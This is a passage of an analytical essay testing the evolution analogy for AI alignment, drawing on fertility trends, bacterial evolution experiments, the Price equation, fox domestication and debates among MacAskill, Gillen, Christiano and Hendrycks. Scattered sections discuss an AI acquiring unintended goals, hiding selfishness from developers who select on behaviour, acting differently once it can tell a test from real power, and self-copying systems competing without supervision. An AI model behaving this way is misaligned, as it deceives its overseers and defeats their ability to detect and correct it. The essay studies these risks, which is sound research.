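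Soares proposed a more extreme test, in which someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once, and almost everyone else would be horrified. He acknowledged one good counterargument, that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since selection would already have found it. The January 2026 post goes further and argues that motives that have little to do with reproduction helped to build industrial civilization, so ancestors who were more obsessed with having babies might have left fewer people alive today. The reader who judged us better than chance saw no way to define this claim, let alone measure it. If the claim is true, it supports the premise, because selection for fitness favoured creatures that didn't have fitness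 as their goal.

The dialogue did change TekhneMakre's mind about wording. Evolution has no preferences about the future, so humans can't have betrayed it. TekhneMakre therefore separated two relations:

- **Selection-misaligned:** a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another.
- **Values-misaligned:** one agent makes a second agent, which goes on to trample the first agent's goals.

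Humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage, meaning that they don't pursue the goal it selected for. They can't be values-misaligned with it, because evolution has no goals of its own for them to act against. AI developers do have such goals, so an AI could be misaligned in both ways. The human case is therefore evidence only about selection-misalignment.

### What birth rates add

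If people's goals differed from maximizing fitness, we might expect them to have fewer children once they could choose, even with plenty of food and medicine. Broadly, that has happened. The world averaged 5 births per woman in 1950 and 2.24 recently, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and United Nations projections show the average falling below 2.1 around 2050. More than two-thirds of people already live in countries below that level, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*

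In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) think world fertility has probably already fallen to the replacement rate. Ben Aris (2026) summarizes their case in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The usual replacement rate of 2.1 assumes the low child mortality of a rich country, so they put the world's rate nearer 2.2, which is roughly where fertility now stands. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. Fertility is falling fastest in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women. Of 236 national trends, 219 are negative and none has levelled off. Kurs's *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* notes that the exact date of the crossing is uncertain, because the gap is only a few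 hundredths of a child per woman and the margin of error can be larger.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to having children. Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, has set aside almost S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, after fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanization do not explain the global pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

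The world average of 2.2 children is evidence of a mismatch mainly because so many people could raise more. The low average itself has no direct effect on relative fitness, because if everyone halves the number of children they have, no gene's share changes. It is also close to the ancestral figure. Human numbers grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so the average woman then had only slightly more than two children who lived to have children of their own. But ancestral parents lost many children to disease and hunger, while modern parents could raise far more than they do.

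Having fewer children and investing more in each doesn't seem to give parents more grandchildren. For a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with four, their children would need to have twice as many children each, on average. But birth rates tend to be lower in wealthier countries, where parents can invest most in each child.

### Could selection catch up?

Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, but now having children depends more on wanting them. David Friedman argues in *Eugenics and Evolution* that a society with reliable birth control selects for different characteristics from one without it. If the desire for children is partly heritable, people who have it should make up a larger share of each generation, and average fertility could then rise again.

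Whether this works depends on how reliably children take after their parents in the family size they want. Suppose one group averages four children per woman, everyone else averages 1.5, and replacement is 2.1. If every child in the large-family group also wants a large family, the group nearly doubles each generation. If 60 percent do and the rest behave like everyone else, the group grows by 14 percent a generation, and its share of the population eventually levels off at 36 percent while the whole population grows. If only half do, the group shrinks by 5 percent a generation, and the whole population declines indefinitely.

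The traits in this calculation could be genetic or cultural. In the comments on Cannell's post, one reader argued that low-fertility groups will be replaced by high-fertility ones. Another replied that the differences between groups are mostly cultural, and that no community has been immune to the general decline as countries develop. National trends show no sign of a recovery in fertility, but a few decades are only one or two generations, so we wouldn't expect to see much yet.

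If selection does catch up, the human mismatch will look partly like a delay, because selection was still operating when conditions changed but took more than a century to respond. That would be mildly encouraging about AI systems that developers keep training under new conditions, but it wouldn't help with a system that could do serious harm before the next correction. Selection also would make people want children more, in the way they now want sugar, without giving them genetic fitness itself as a goal.

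### Whose goals, over what period, by what measure?

Much of the disagreement about the premise disappears once people specify whose goals or success they are judging, over what period, and by what measure.

| Who | Period | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Last 10,000 years | Number of people | Enormous success |
| Species | Next 300 years, if low birth rates spread everywhere | Number of people | Steep decline |
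| Typical person | Today | Has fitness as a goal | No |
| Typical person | Today | Wants children like themselves | Often |
| Typical person | Today | Children, compared with the number they could have | Far short |
| Gene | Any | Share of the gene pool | No overall verdict, since one variant's gain is another's loss |

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso calculate in *After the Spike*, excerpted on Literary Hub, that a peak population of 10 billion could fall below 2 billion within three hundred years if birth rates already common in many countries became universal. Cannell would not count this forecast as evidence. He wanted to judge only by history, since predicting that humans will eventually score badly assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

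One drawback of that rule is that someone who judged only by results in 1800 would have found no mismatch, since there were about a billion people, the population was rising and large families were normal. Cannell points out that condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, and people multiplied anyway. But those methods were much less reliable than modern ones. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky emphasizes that farming didn't break the link with fitness and that contraception arrived in a burst of technology very late in the process. A good record before such a change is weak evidence about what happens after it. We can also examine people's present motives without forecasting anything.

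Cannell finds the human species a better comparison for AI than an individual person, because he expects many AI systems with differing goals. He argued that a population can serve a criterion well even when most of its members don't, because their departures from it partly cancel out. He also considered a medieval person who took over the world by magic and remade it to suit themselves, and gave a 50 to 90 percent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. He acknowledged that the remaining risk would be very high if the same odds applied to AI, so even his account is reassuring only if power stays spread out.

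The goal inference concerns what an individual system wants after an optimizer has shaped it, so the relevant rows are those about a typical person. On those rows, the premise holds in a moderate form. People don't have fitness as a goal, but several of their goals still overlap with it, including the widespread desire for children.

### Hanson's objection

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the 2025 book, Robin Hanson said that its core arguments "prove way too much". He argued that if we can infer almost nothing from selection or training about what a mind will later want, that applies to our own descendants as well as to AI. They will change through natural selection and culture, we can't predict what they will want, and they will be far more powerful than any group that stays as we are now. By the book's reasoning, we should expect them to kill that group and should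 try to prevent all such change.

Some people told Hanson that AI differs because it may change faster. He replied that cultural change is fast too, and that he didn't see why clock time should matter more than the number of events the creatures live through. Others said human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thought culture made people quite pliable.

One of the book's authors replied in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that good things survive into the future when creatures that value them deliberately make other creatures that value them. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, the author argued, but a competent engineer's changes may not. Hanson asked whether such knowledgeable changes were more feasible for human descendants than for AI, and noted that the book doesn't discuss them. Another reader objected that the book denies only that we can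 predict the details, such as a preference for ice cream over bear fat with honey and salt. Hanson answered that if we could predict the broad features of an AI's values, we could build AIs with ones we liked.

That last answer is a little hasty, because being able to predict an outcome doesn't always mean being able to choose it. But his objection does show that evolution's failure to instil the goal of fitness can't by itself explain why we should fear AI more than our great-grandchildren. Unlike AI systems, our great-grandchildren will inherit nearly the same brains as ours, and they will probably love, fear and enjoy much the same things. AI systems do learn from what people have written, though, so the argument needs a further premise about how much human values depend on inheriting a human brain. The ice cream example doesn't provide one.

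Calling the human outcome a failure also seems odd. Love, friendship and the enjoyment of beauty came from the same process that gave us a taste for sucralose, and hardly anyone would give them up to become better at spreading genes. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that we should celebrate these values, which they describe as by-products of a process that was selecting for something else.

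Our approval of human goals is very little evidence that goal mismatches usually turn out well, because we are judging the outcome by the values it gave us. An AI that ended up with strange goals would presumably approve of them too. Nobody was harmed when human goals departed from fitness, because natural selection has no interests. If an AI's goals depart from those its developers intended, people will be in the position that natural selection occupied, and they have interests that could be harmed.

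## What would have to vary to know why human goals turned out as they did?

The mismatch between human goals and fitness has different implications for AI depending on what caused it. If people don't want fitness because no ancestor had the concept, we learn little about language models, whose training data includes a great deal about what their developers want. If the reason is that selection acted on behaviour and could not act directly on motives, most AI training has the same limitation.

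At least five features of human evolution could have caused the mismatch. Testing each one would take a different experiment, and nobody could run any of these experiments on our ancestors.

| Feature | What to change | What to expect if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No ancestor could represent fitness | Give them the concept while selection is still shaping their motives | A desire for fitness itself spreads |
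| Feedback came once per lifetime | Score each decision soon after it happens | Goals come closer to fitness as scores become more frequent |
| Selection acted on a small genome | Adjust the brain's connections directly | Goals come closer to fitness as control becomes more direct |
| No overseer corrected errors | Add one who watches for stray motives and intervenes | Stray motives appear but don't last |
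| The environment changed abruptly | Spread the same change over thousands of generations | Motives keep pace, and people go on having many children |

Selection by score is a sixth candidate, and the most general. Testing it would require a process that selects minds by examining their motives.

### Arguing about a history that didn't happen

In 1991 the political scientist James Fearon discussed what researchers can do when they have no second case to compare. Anyone who claims that one thing caused another in a single case is also claiming that, without the first, the second would not have happened or would have been less likely. That implied claim is about a history nobody observed, and Fearon wanted researchers to make it openly and give the facts and theories they rely on.

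Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments in 1996. A good counterfactual states clearly what changes and what follows. Its assumptions are compatible with each other and with the change. It rewrites as little history as possible and agrees with both established theory and established statistical patterns. It also has implications that people can check in other cases, which Tetlock and Belkin called projectability.

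The claim that people would want fitness if their ancestors had understood it is vague until someone specifies which ancestors, and how much they understood. It also has trouble with compatibility, because it's hard to change the ancestors' understanding without changing much else. A species that grasped genetics would need language, arithmetic and probably schools, and would soon have farms and contraceptives too. But the claim does well on projectability, since researchers can train AI systems that understand the training criterion and others that don't.

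A claim about the pace of change does better on the earlier tests. If reliable contraception had spread over a thousand generations instead of a few, ordinary selection theory predicts that a stronger desire for children would have had time to spread. Even a variant with a 1 percent advantage can become nearly universal in that time.

A counterfactual can pass all six tests and still mislead if the outcome had two causes, each sufficient on its own. If two lamps light a room, someone who switches off only one at a time will find the room still lit and may conclude that neither lamp matters. Similarly, the lack of a concept of fitness and the lack of an overseer might each have been enough to stop people from acquiring fitness as a goal. In that case, removing only one would not have changed the outcome. Five features that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Human history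 shows one of these combinations, and changing the features one at a time would add only five more.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Biologists can rerun evolution in bacteria, but what they learn depends heavily on what they change, as one famous experiment shows. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in flasks containing a little glucose. His team has moved them to fresh medium every day and frozen samples every 500 generations. The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved a way to use the citrate, although each tested billions of mutations, according to the abstract of a 2008 paper by Zachary Blount and colleagues, reproduced in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*.

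Then one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* recounts that Blount searched its frozen ancestors and found no citrate eaters in the first 31,000 generations, but at generation 31,500 they made up 0.5 percent of the population. By generation 33,000 there were stronger citrate eaters, and the population had grown several-fold.

An extremely rare mutation could explain this, or something in that population's history might have made it more likely. To find out, Blount restarted evolution from samples the lab had frozen at many points, beginning with the original ancestor. If it took only one rare mutation, citrate eaters should have been equally likely to evolve from any starting point. But in three sets of replays, they evolved much more often from later generations than from earlier ones, according to National Geographic's *History restricts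 and guides the evolution of innovations*.

Later research identified part of that history. The bacteria had adapted early on to feeding on acetate, which other cells in the flask release. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that this seems to have altered their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly useful instead of harmful. The first citrate eaters were weak, and competitors with much better mutations could have wiped them out, but such mutations had become rarer as the populations adapted. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) likewise concludes that the population had to keep its potential to adapt until competition subsided.

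Another laboratory changed the conditions instead of the starting point. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or nearly so, and obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and further improvements came within 100. Six of the 46 mutants came from the strain Lenski had started with, all after 63 days.

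One of those six evolved in a medium equivalent to Lenski's, with the same small amount of glucose. But Lenski's bacteria received fresh glucose every day, and these received it once a week. Each supply was enough for about six generations, so citrate was the main food left for much of the week, and nine weekly rounds came to only about 54 generations. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the experimental conditions had made citrate eating rare in Lenski's flasks.

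They also removed single genes. Without the gene for a citrate transporter that *E. coli* already uses when there is no oxygen, the bacteria never became citrate eaters. Without the gene for a second transporter, which recovers a substance the cell gives up as it takes in citrate, they produced one citrate eater, after 134 days. Other strains in the same medium took 30 to 43 days.

The two groups disagree about how special the original event was, but their results are compatible. Under Lenski's conditions, a population's history made a large difference to whether it would evolve the ability to eat citrate. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no further citrate eaters arose in his experiment over the next twenty years. Under harsher conditions, bacteria with none of that history evolved the ability in weeks.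 So there are two correct answers to why it took 31,000 generations in Lenski's experiment. One comes from comparing early and late bacteria in the same conditions, and the other from comparing Lenski's conditions with different ones.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) distinguishes replays in which identical populations evolve under identical conditions from experiments that vary the populations' earlier history. We would learn little about human motives from the first kind. If someone started twelve identical populations of apes in twelve identical Africas, and none ended up with fitness as a goal, we would learn that the outcome was reliable under those conditions. We still wouldn't know which of the five features had caused it, because all twelve populations would have had all five.

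*E. coli* rarely evolved to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen in Lenski's flasks, but it did so quickly after a modest change in feeding. Similarly, selection's failure to give people the goal of fitness over millions of years doesn't show that the goal is hard to instil under other conditions. But direct selection worked quickly on the bacteria partly because they already had a suitable transporter and only had to switch it on, and our ancestors may have had nothing comparable.

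### Could selection have produced a desire for fitness?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) bases one explanation on description length, the amount of information needed to specify something. Early humans couldn't infer from their senses that DNA existed, or how their actions affected its spread. To make them want fitness, the genome would have had to encode a model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness. A desire for food or an aversion to pain takes much less information to specify, because it relates directly to things they could already sense. An optimizer that favours short specifications will therefore tend to produce desires like these.

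Pope goes further and argues that evolution had almost no chance of making humans value inclusive genetic fitness, because selection can only act on differences between individuals. None of our ancestors had the concept, so none of them could have been slightly more inclined than the others to value it.

A standard result in evolutionary theory, the Price equation, makes this exact. If children inherit a trait faithfully, selection changes its average value by

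Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is an individual's value of the trait, *w* is their number of offspring, *w̄* is the average number, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together. Suppose half a population has a certain desire and averages 2.2 children each, while the other half lacks it and averages 1.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average number of children is 2, so the share with the desire rises by 0.05, from 50 percent to 55 percent. If nobody has the desire, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero, however useful the desire would have been.

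*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a post about aligning AI by training on human feedback, argues that modern AI systems largely understand ideas such as kindness, so there should in principle be a way to locate kindness inside a system and strengthen it. Evolution had no way to do the same with an idea of fitness in humans. If that explains why human goals don't match fitness, the post argues, it gives little reason to expect a similar mismatch in AI.

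A commenter replied with something close to a natural experiment. Early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the total with other people's, which is a very good measure of fitness and needs no knowledge of genes. The commenter argued that if the missing concept had been the main obstacle, people should have evolved to plan directly for as many grandchildren as possible. The commenter liked the thought of a couple of grandchildren better than none, but found a hundred worse, and was motivated far more from day to day by wanting to read books.

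The author answered that evolution probably has given people some desire for surviving grandchildren. For this to become a dominant goal, some people would have had to want grandchildren, plan for them, carry out the plans, and do better as a result, and their genes would have had to be able to strengthen the tendency. Any of these conditions might have failed. The commenter suspected similar obstacles. Our ancestors might not have been able to spare the time to think, or might not have been clever enough for such long plans. Evolution might have been limited to adapting existing machinery, or perhaps no small change to the genome would have had the right effect.

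The grandchildren example seems to refute the strong claim that having a concept is enough to produce the matching goal. The missing concept may still have mattered, since supplying it might have helped if some other obstacle had also been removed.

Hubinger and colleagues give a second explanation that leads to a different prediction. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Selection spares the child this calculation by building in desires for things that usually help. On this account, even ancestors who understood fitness perfectly would have evolved a dislike of pain for its own sake, as long as thinking took time and mistakes were harmful. Giving them the concept of fitness would then have reduced the mismatch between their goals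 and fitness less than giving them faster brains.

People today can understand fitness and still be indifferent to it. This is only a weak test of either explanation, because humans learned about fitness after selection had shaped their motives.

### Feedback, the genome and sudden change

The number of children a person leaves is a poor guide to which of their decisions were good. It is known only decades after many of those decisions, and it depends partly on luck, since a falling tree can kill someone with excellent genes. An optimizer that scores many decisions separately gets much more information about which ones were good. If rare feedback caused the mismatch between human goals and reproductive success, most AI training should produce less of a mismatch, though training on long tasks with a single score at the end would have some of the same problem.

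An example from Hubinger and colleagues suggests that frequent scoring isn't enough to determine which goal a system learns. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the training criterion counts only whether the lamp is lit. A system that wants light and a system that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can, so they will earn the same score however many trials are run. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but a process that selects only on behaviour won't use that information. Trials in which the button was broken and the lamp had another switch would help to distinguish the two systems. So the variety of situations may matter more than the number of scores.

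The small size of the genome probably limited what selection could do. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding at most two bits, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. That leaves about one bit for every 16,000 connections, so the genome can't specify a brain in detail and has to rely on general rules and learning. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel, and point out that deep learning has none because it sets each parameter directly.

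Pope also emphasises that genes have no direct access to the ideas a brain later learns, so they can influence values only indirectly. One reply is that selection only has to favour gene variants that happen to produce useful behaviour, without locating any idea in the brain, which is how other complicated instincts evolved.

Removing the funnel might not remove the mismatch. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every optimizer to prefer simple solutions, partly because neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty for complexity. Many more goals differ from the criterion than match it, so they expect that several mismatched goals will usually be simpler than any matching one. If so, the funnel worsened the mismatch in humans, but gradient descent would still produce a milder one.

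Abrupt change explains why the difference between people's goals and fitness began to affect how many children they have. It may be the most important feature on the list for explaining why birth rates fell when people became richer. But it can't explain why people lack fitness as a goal, because hunter-gatherers lacked it too.

The kind of change may also matter as much as its speed. One participant in a 2025 discussion of the evolution analogy pointed out that modern people have far more options than hunter-gatherers, and so far more ways to satisfy a desire without its old side effects. An AI that goes from answering questions to having real power would go through a similar change. The participant doubted that developers could test for this safely, because they can't hand over real power as an experiment, and a clever system may not believe a simulation, so its behavior there might not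 show what it would do with real power.

### What an overseer could change

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill criticised the use of evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He objected mainly that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would go on maximising fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He listed four advantages developers have over evolution. They can observe a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape individual minds throughout training, while evolution only selected among randomly varied genomes. They can at least partly inspect a system's internal workings. They can also train away a general desire for power, which evolution strongly favoured.

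Each of these advantages implies a claim about how human evolution would have gone under different conditions:

- **Wide testing:** if something had tried out early humans in cities with contraceptives and sweeteners, and had let only those who still pursued fitness reproduce, people would want fitness today.
- **Fine shaping:** if something had adjusted each brain directly and often, people's goals would be closer to fitness.
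- **Inspection:** if something had been able to read motives and select on them, a stray motive could not have survived just because it produced the right behaviour.
- **No reward for power:** if ambition had brought no extra descendants, people would be less ambitious.

The claim about testing is more doubtful than it looks. Selection in test cities would favour people who behave well there, and some of them might have other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour in those cities. Wider tests would rule out more of these motives, but not those that change behaviour only in situations nobody thought to test.

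Fine shaping combines the second and third features in the table, so its value depends on whether rare feedback or the genome explains why people don't want fitness. Inspection seems most likely to matter, because it is the only one of the four that would remove selection by behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019, but thought that the tools for understanding networks were then too limited. MacAskill's point about power suggests that an AI with the wrong goals could be less dangerous than the human case implies. It does little to explain why people don't want fitness, since less ambitious humans might be just as indifferent to their genes.

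Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the argument. Gillen reads the book as using evolution to show that the relationship between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated, even within a single training run. MacAskill's points concern the whole research process, in which people look at the results and try again. The book's pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premises that some of the odd preferences will be hard to notice, some will be hard to fix, and some will appear only after an AI has reflected at length, changed itself or built other AIs. Gillen saw wide testing and inspection as ways of noticing problems, and MacAskill's other two points as ways of fixing them. He took the strange behaviour of existing language models as evidence that current methods do neither very well.

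Another participant asked which of MacAskill's points couldn't apply to a single training process. Gillen explained that he meant gradient descent running on a training set, with nobody examining the results and making adjustments. The participant thought this definition was extremely narrow and that few of the book's readers would have it in mind. He or she said that if the argument was about this kind of training, the book should have explained how it carries over to training as companies practise it. Gillen agreed that the book doesn't discuss this carefully, but didn't think a general audience needed it to. He thought anyone who accepts that odd goals are hard to detect from behaviour, and that fixes often fail in new situations, can work out what will happen when developers examine results and make adjustments.

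Gillen and MacAskill disagree partly about what to vary, much as the two groups of bacteriologists did. Gillen is asking what a training process does when nobody intervenes, and human evolution is one real example of that. MacAskill is asking what happens when somebody does intervene, which never happened in human evolution. Gillen's distinction therefore makes the analogy easier to defend, because the analogy has less to support. The argument now depends mostly on the premises about noticing and fixing problems, and evolution can't support those because nobody was trying to notice or fix anything. It doesn't support MacAskill either, since it doesn't show that an overseer would have succeeded.

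In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms, another AI safety researcher, accepts MacAskill's basic objection but doubts that developers will use their advantages. He thinks developers who plan to build a generally intelligent AI should at least give it a fairly simple, well-understood goal and train it in many environments, including some designed to expose failures. They should then test it in new environments that they expect to be difficult, and start from scratch if it fails. Harms thinks this has some chance of producing a reasonably safe system even with current techniques, but he predicts that the first company to build a generally intelligent AI won't focus on making its goals hold up under changed conditions.

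That prediction is about how companies behave, so studying human evolution won't settle it. The effect of having an overseer at all is easier to investigate, because animal breeders have chosen which animals reproduce for thousands of years. But they too have mostly selected for what they could see.

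## Can animal breeding and individual human learning supply more cases?

Critics of the evolution analogy have proposed two other biological processes as closer comparisons: animal breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce, and the learning a person does in a lifetime. They resemble AI training in different respects.

| | Natural selection | Breeding | Learning in a lifetime | AI training |
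|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | Mostly genes, through an inborn reward system | Developers |
| What the process changes | Genes | Genes | Connections in a brain | Parameters of a network |
| How often | Once a generation | Once a generation | Continually | Continually during training |
| Who looks for mistakes | Nobody | The breeder | Parents and teachers | Developers |

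### Breeding for friendliness

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Christiano suggested that breeding was a better analogy for machine learning than natural selection. He considered natural selection a fairly weak analogy, mainly because people can deliberately shape training, and he thought breeding pointed to a different and "much more tentative" conclusion. In his view, humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until abilities were far beyond ours.

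His prediction depends on the breeding programme never stopping. Yudkowsky worries about a system that is trained at a low level of intelligence and then has to behave well at a much higher one. Christiano replied that existing training methods don't need such a leap, because developers can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually rises. In a breeding programme, this would mean that each generation was only a little more intelligent than the last one that passed the tests.

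A participant in an earlier online discussion added that docility is a much easier target than devotion to a precise and complicated goal, and thought people might be able to breed docile superhumans with today's basic methods. Nobody has tried anything like that, but a fox farm in Siberia has bred foxes for friendliness.

### The Siberian foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the experiment in Novosibirsk in 1959 with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens. He suspected that many features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, are by-products of selection for tameness. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), an experimenter offered each pup food by hand every month while trying to stroke it. The team gave each fox a final grade when it was seven or eight months old, and put those that fled or bit in the lowest class. Typically no more than 4 or 5 percent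 of the males and about 20 percent of the females bred. The team selected only for tameness and didn't train the foxes, which spent most of their lives in cages and had only brief contact with people.

In the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, so the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut says these foxes made up 2 percent of that generation. Their share rose to 18 percent by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations. It was still about 70 percent in early 2017, after 58 generations, though Trut describes the recent foxes as friendlier than ever.

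A standard formula helps explain the early speed. Each generation, a trait's average shifts by *h*²*S*, where *S* is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's and *h*² is the heritable share of the variation. Trut's team found that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 percent of males average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20 percent of females average 1.4. The parents together average about 1.7, so their offspring should gain 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox as tame as the tamest of a billion founders. The real rate was probably lower, since selection uses up variation, but the calculation doesn't require any new mutations.

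The founders of the Russian fox experiment came from fur farms, not from the wild as in the popular story of wild foxes becoming pets within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and vixens often ate their young. Experts of the time linked docility to fertility, and photographs from the 1920s show remarkably friendly animals. A Canadian dealer supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and all 24 foxes sampled from the experiment had maternal DNA of Canadian origin.

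Trut had already acknowledged that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, but it is less clear whether anyone had bred them to be tame on purpose. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, refers to more than 50 generations of earlier selection for docility, but Lord and colleagues found no reports of deliberate selection for friendliness. They also note that Belyaev tried wild river otters and gave up because few bred in captivity. Geneticists who study the tame foxes infer, in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, that the fast response to selection drew on variation the founders already had.

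So the experiment shows that a breeder can quickly make a rare disposition common, which is easier than creating one from nothing. The comparison with AI may still hold, because language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before developers start to shape their characters. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they therefore need to understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes these ideas more likely to end up structuring their motives. A developer who strengthens a helpful character that a model can already imitate is doing something similar to Belyaev.

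Belyaev's foxes appear to enjoy human company, as he had hoped. They presumably don't want to pass tameness tests or leave descendants, even though the tests decided which of them bred. A breeder can therefore get the intended motive even if no animal adopts the selection criterion as a goal. Judging the foxes as people usually judge humans, by whether they want to meet their selection criterion, would wrongly count the breeding as a failure.

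The fox experiment doesn't show why selection worked better at making foxes tame than at making humans pursue fitness, because Belyaev both added an overseer and chose a much easier target. A fox can see and smell a person, but our ancestors couldn't perceive fitness.

The foxes' friendliness also seems to have been narrower than it looked. When experimenters tested pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. In 1974, Trut moved into a small house with an elite fox called Pushinka, which came to follow her around and lie at her feet. One evening a night guard walked by, and Pushinka ran at him, barking like a guard dog, until Trut spoke to him calmly. Trut took this as proof of doglike loyalty. But Pushinka had also been aggressive towards a human, after fifteen generations of selection for friendliness to humans, in a situation the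 tests had never included.

### Dogs, selfishness and control

Dogs have lived with people for far longer, and most of them are safe company. One defender of the breeding analogy says that dogs have lower stress hormone levels and smaller adrenal glands than wolves, and that the breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression. It's harder to tell how much of this came from deliberate breeding. Trut notes that wolves may have partly domesticated themselves by moving into a new niche near people. Lord and colleagues report that some of the strongest genetic signs of selection in dogs involve starch digestion, probably an adaptation to human food. Dogs also vary more in colour than wolves, and females come into heat about every eight months instead of once a year. The common claim that domestication shrank dogs' brains is less certain, because it relies on comparing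 them with modern wolves, which are not their ancestors. The effects of deliberate selection are easier to see in recent lines. In one study, dogs descended from nervous founders changed within three generations.

Dogs bear most directly on a 2023 argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. He argued that competition between AI systems will meet the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success), and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, answer that breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders got meek, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing, and they bred vicious dogs when they wanted them. On this account, what matters is who controls reproduction. Humans controlled it for AI when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since GPT-4 did not produce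 GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also accept that Hendrycks's argument would apply to systems that "went feral" by copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

They consider the objection that a clever AI might work out what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They answer that the AI would have to be selfish already. For natural selection to be the cause of that selfishness, it would also have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. They know of no good argument that this would happen.

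This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument is about where selfishness would come from. It doesn't answer the goal inference, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside other kinds of deception. If training has given a system the wrong goal for some other reason, and the system knows what its developers want to see, developers who keep the best-behaved candidates might keep that system. We can't estimate how likely this is from the breeding record, because presumably no dog or fox has ever understood what its breeder was selecting for.

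### What the breeder doesn't notice

After Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book, a critic asked how they would answer Christiano's point about breeding, which the book didn't seem to address. A staff member at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a personal reply based on tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection hid them from deer while leaving them conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. The staff member argued that developers likewise shape only the traits they know how to test, and everything else is free to vary. Breeders at least start with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, yet they couldn't produce pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems.

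The tiger and the pug illustrate different failures. Deer can't see that a tiger is orange, but breeders could hear pugs struggling for breath and kept breeding them because the fault came with the flat face they wanted. Better tests would help developers detect traits they can't see, but wouldn't fix faults they have already seen and decided to tolerate.

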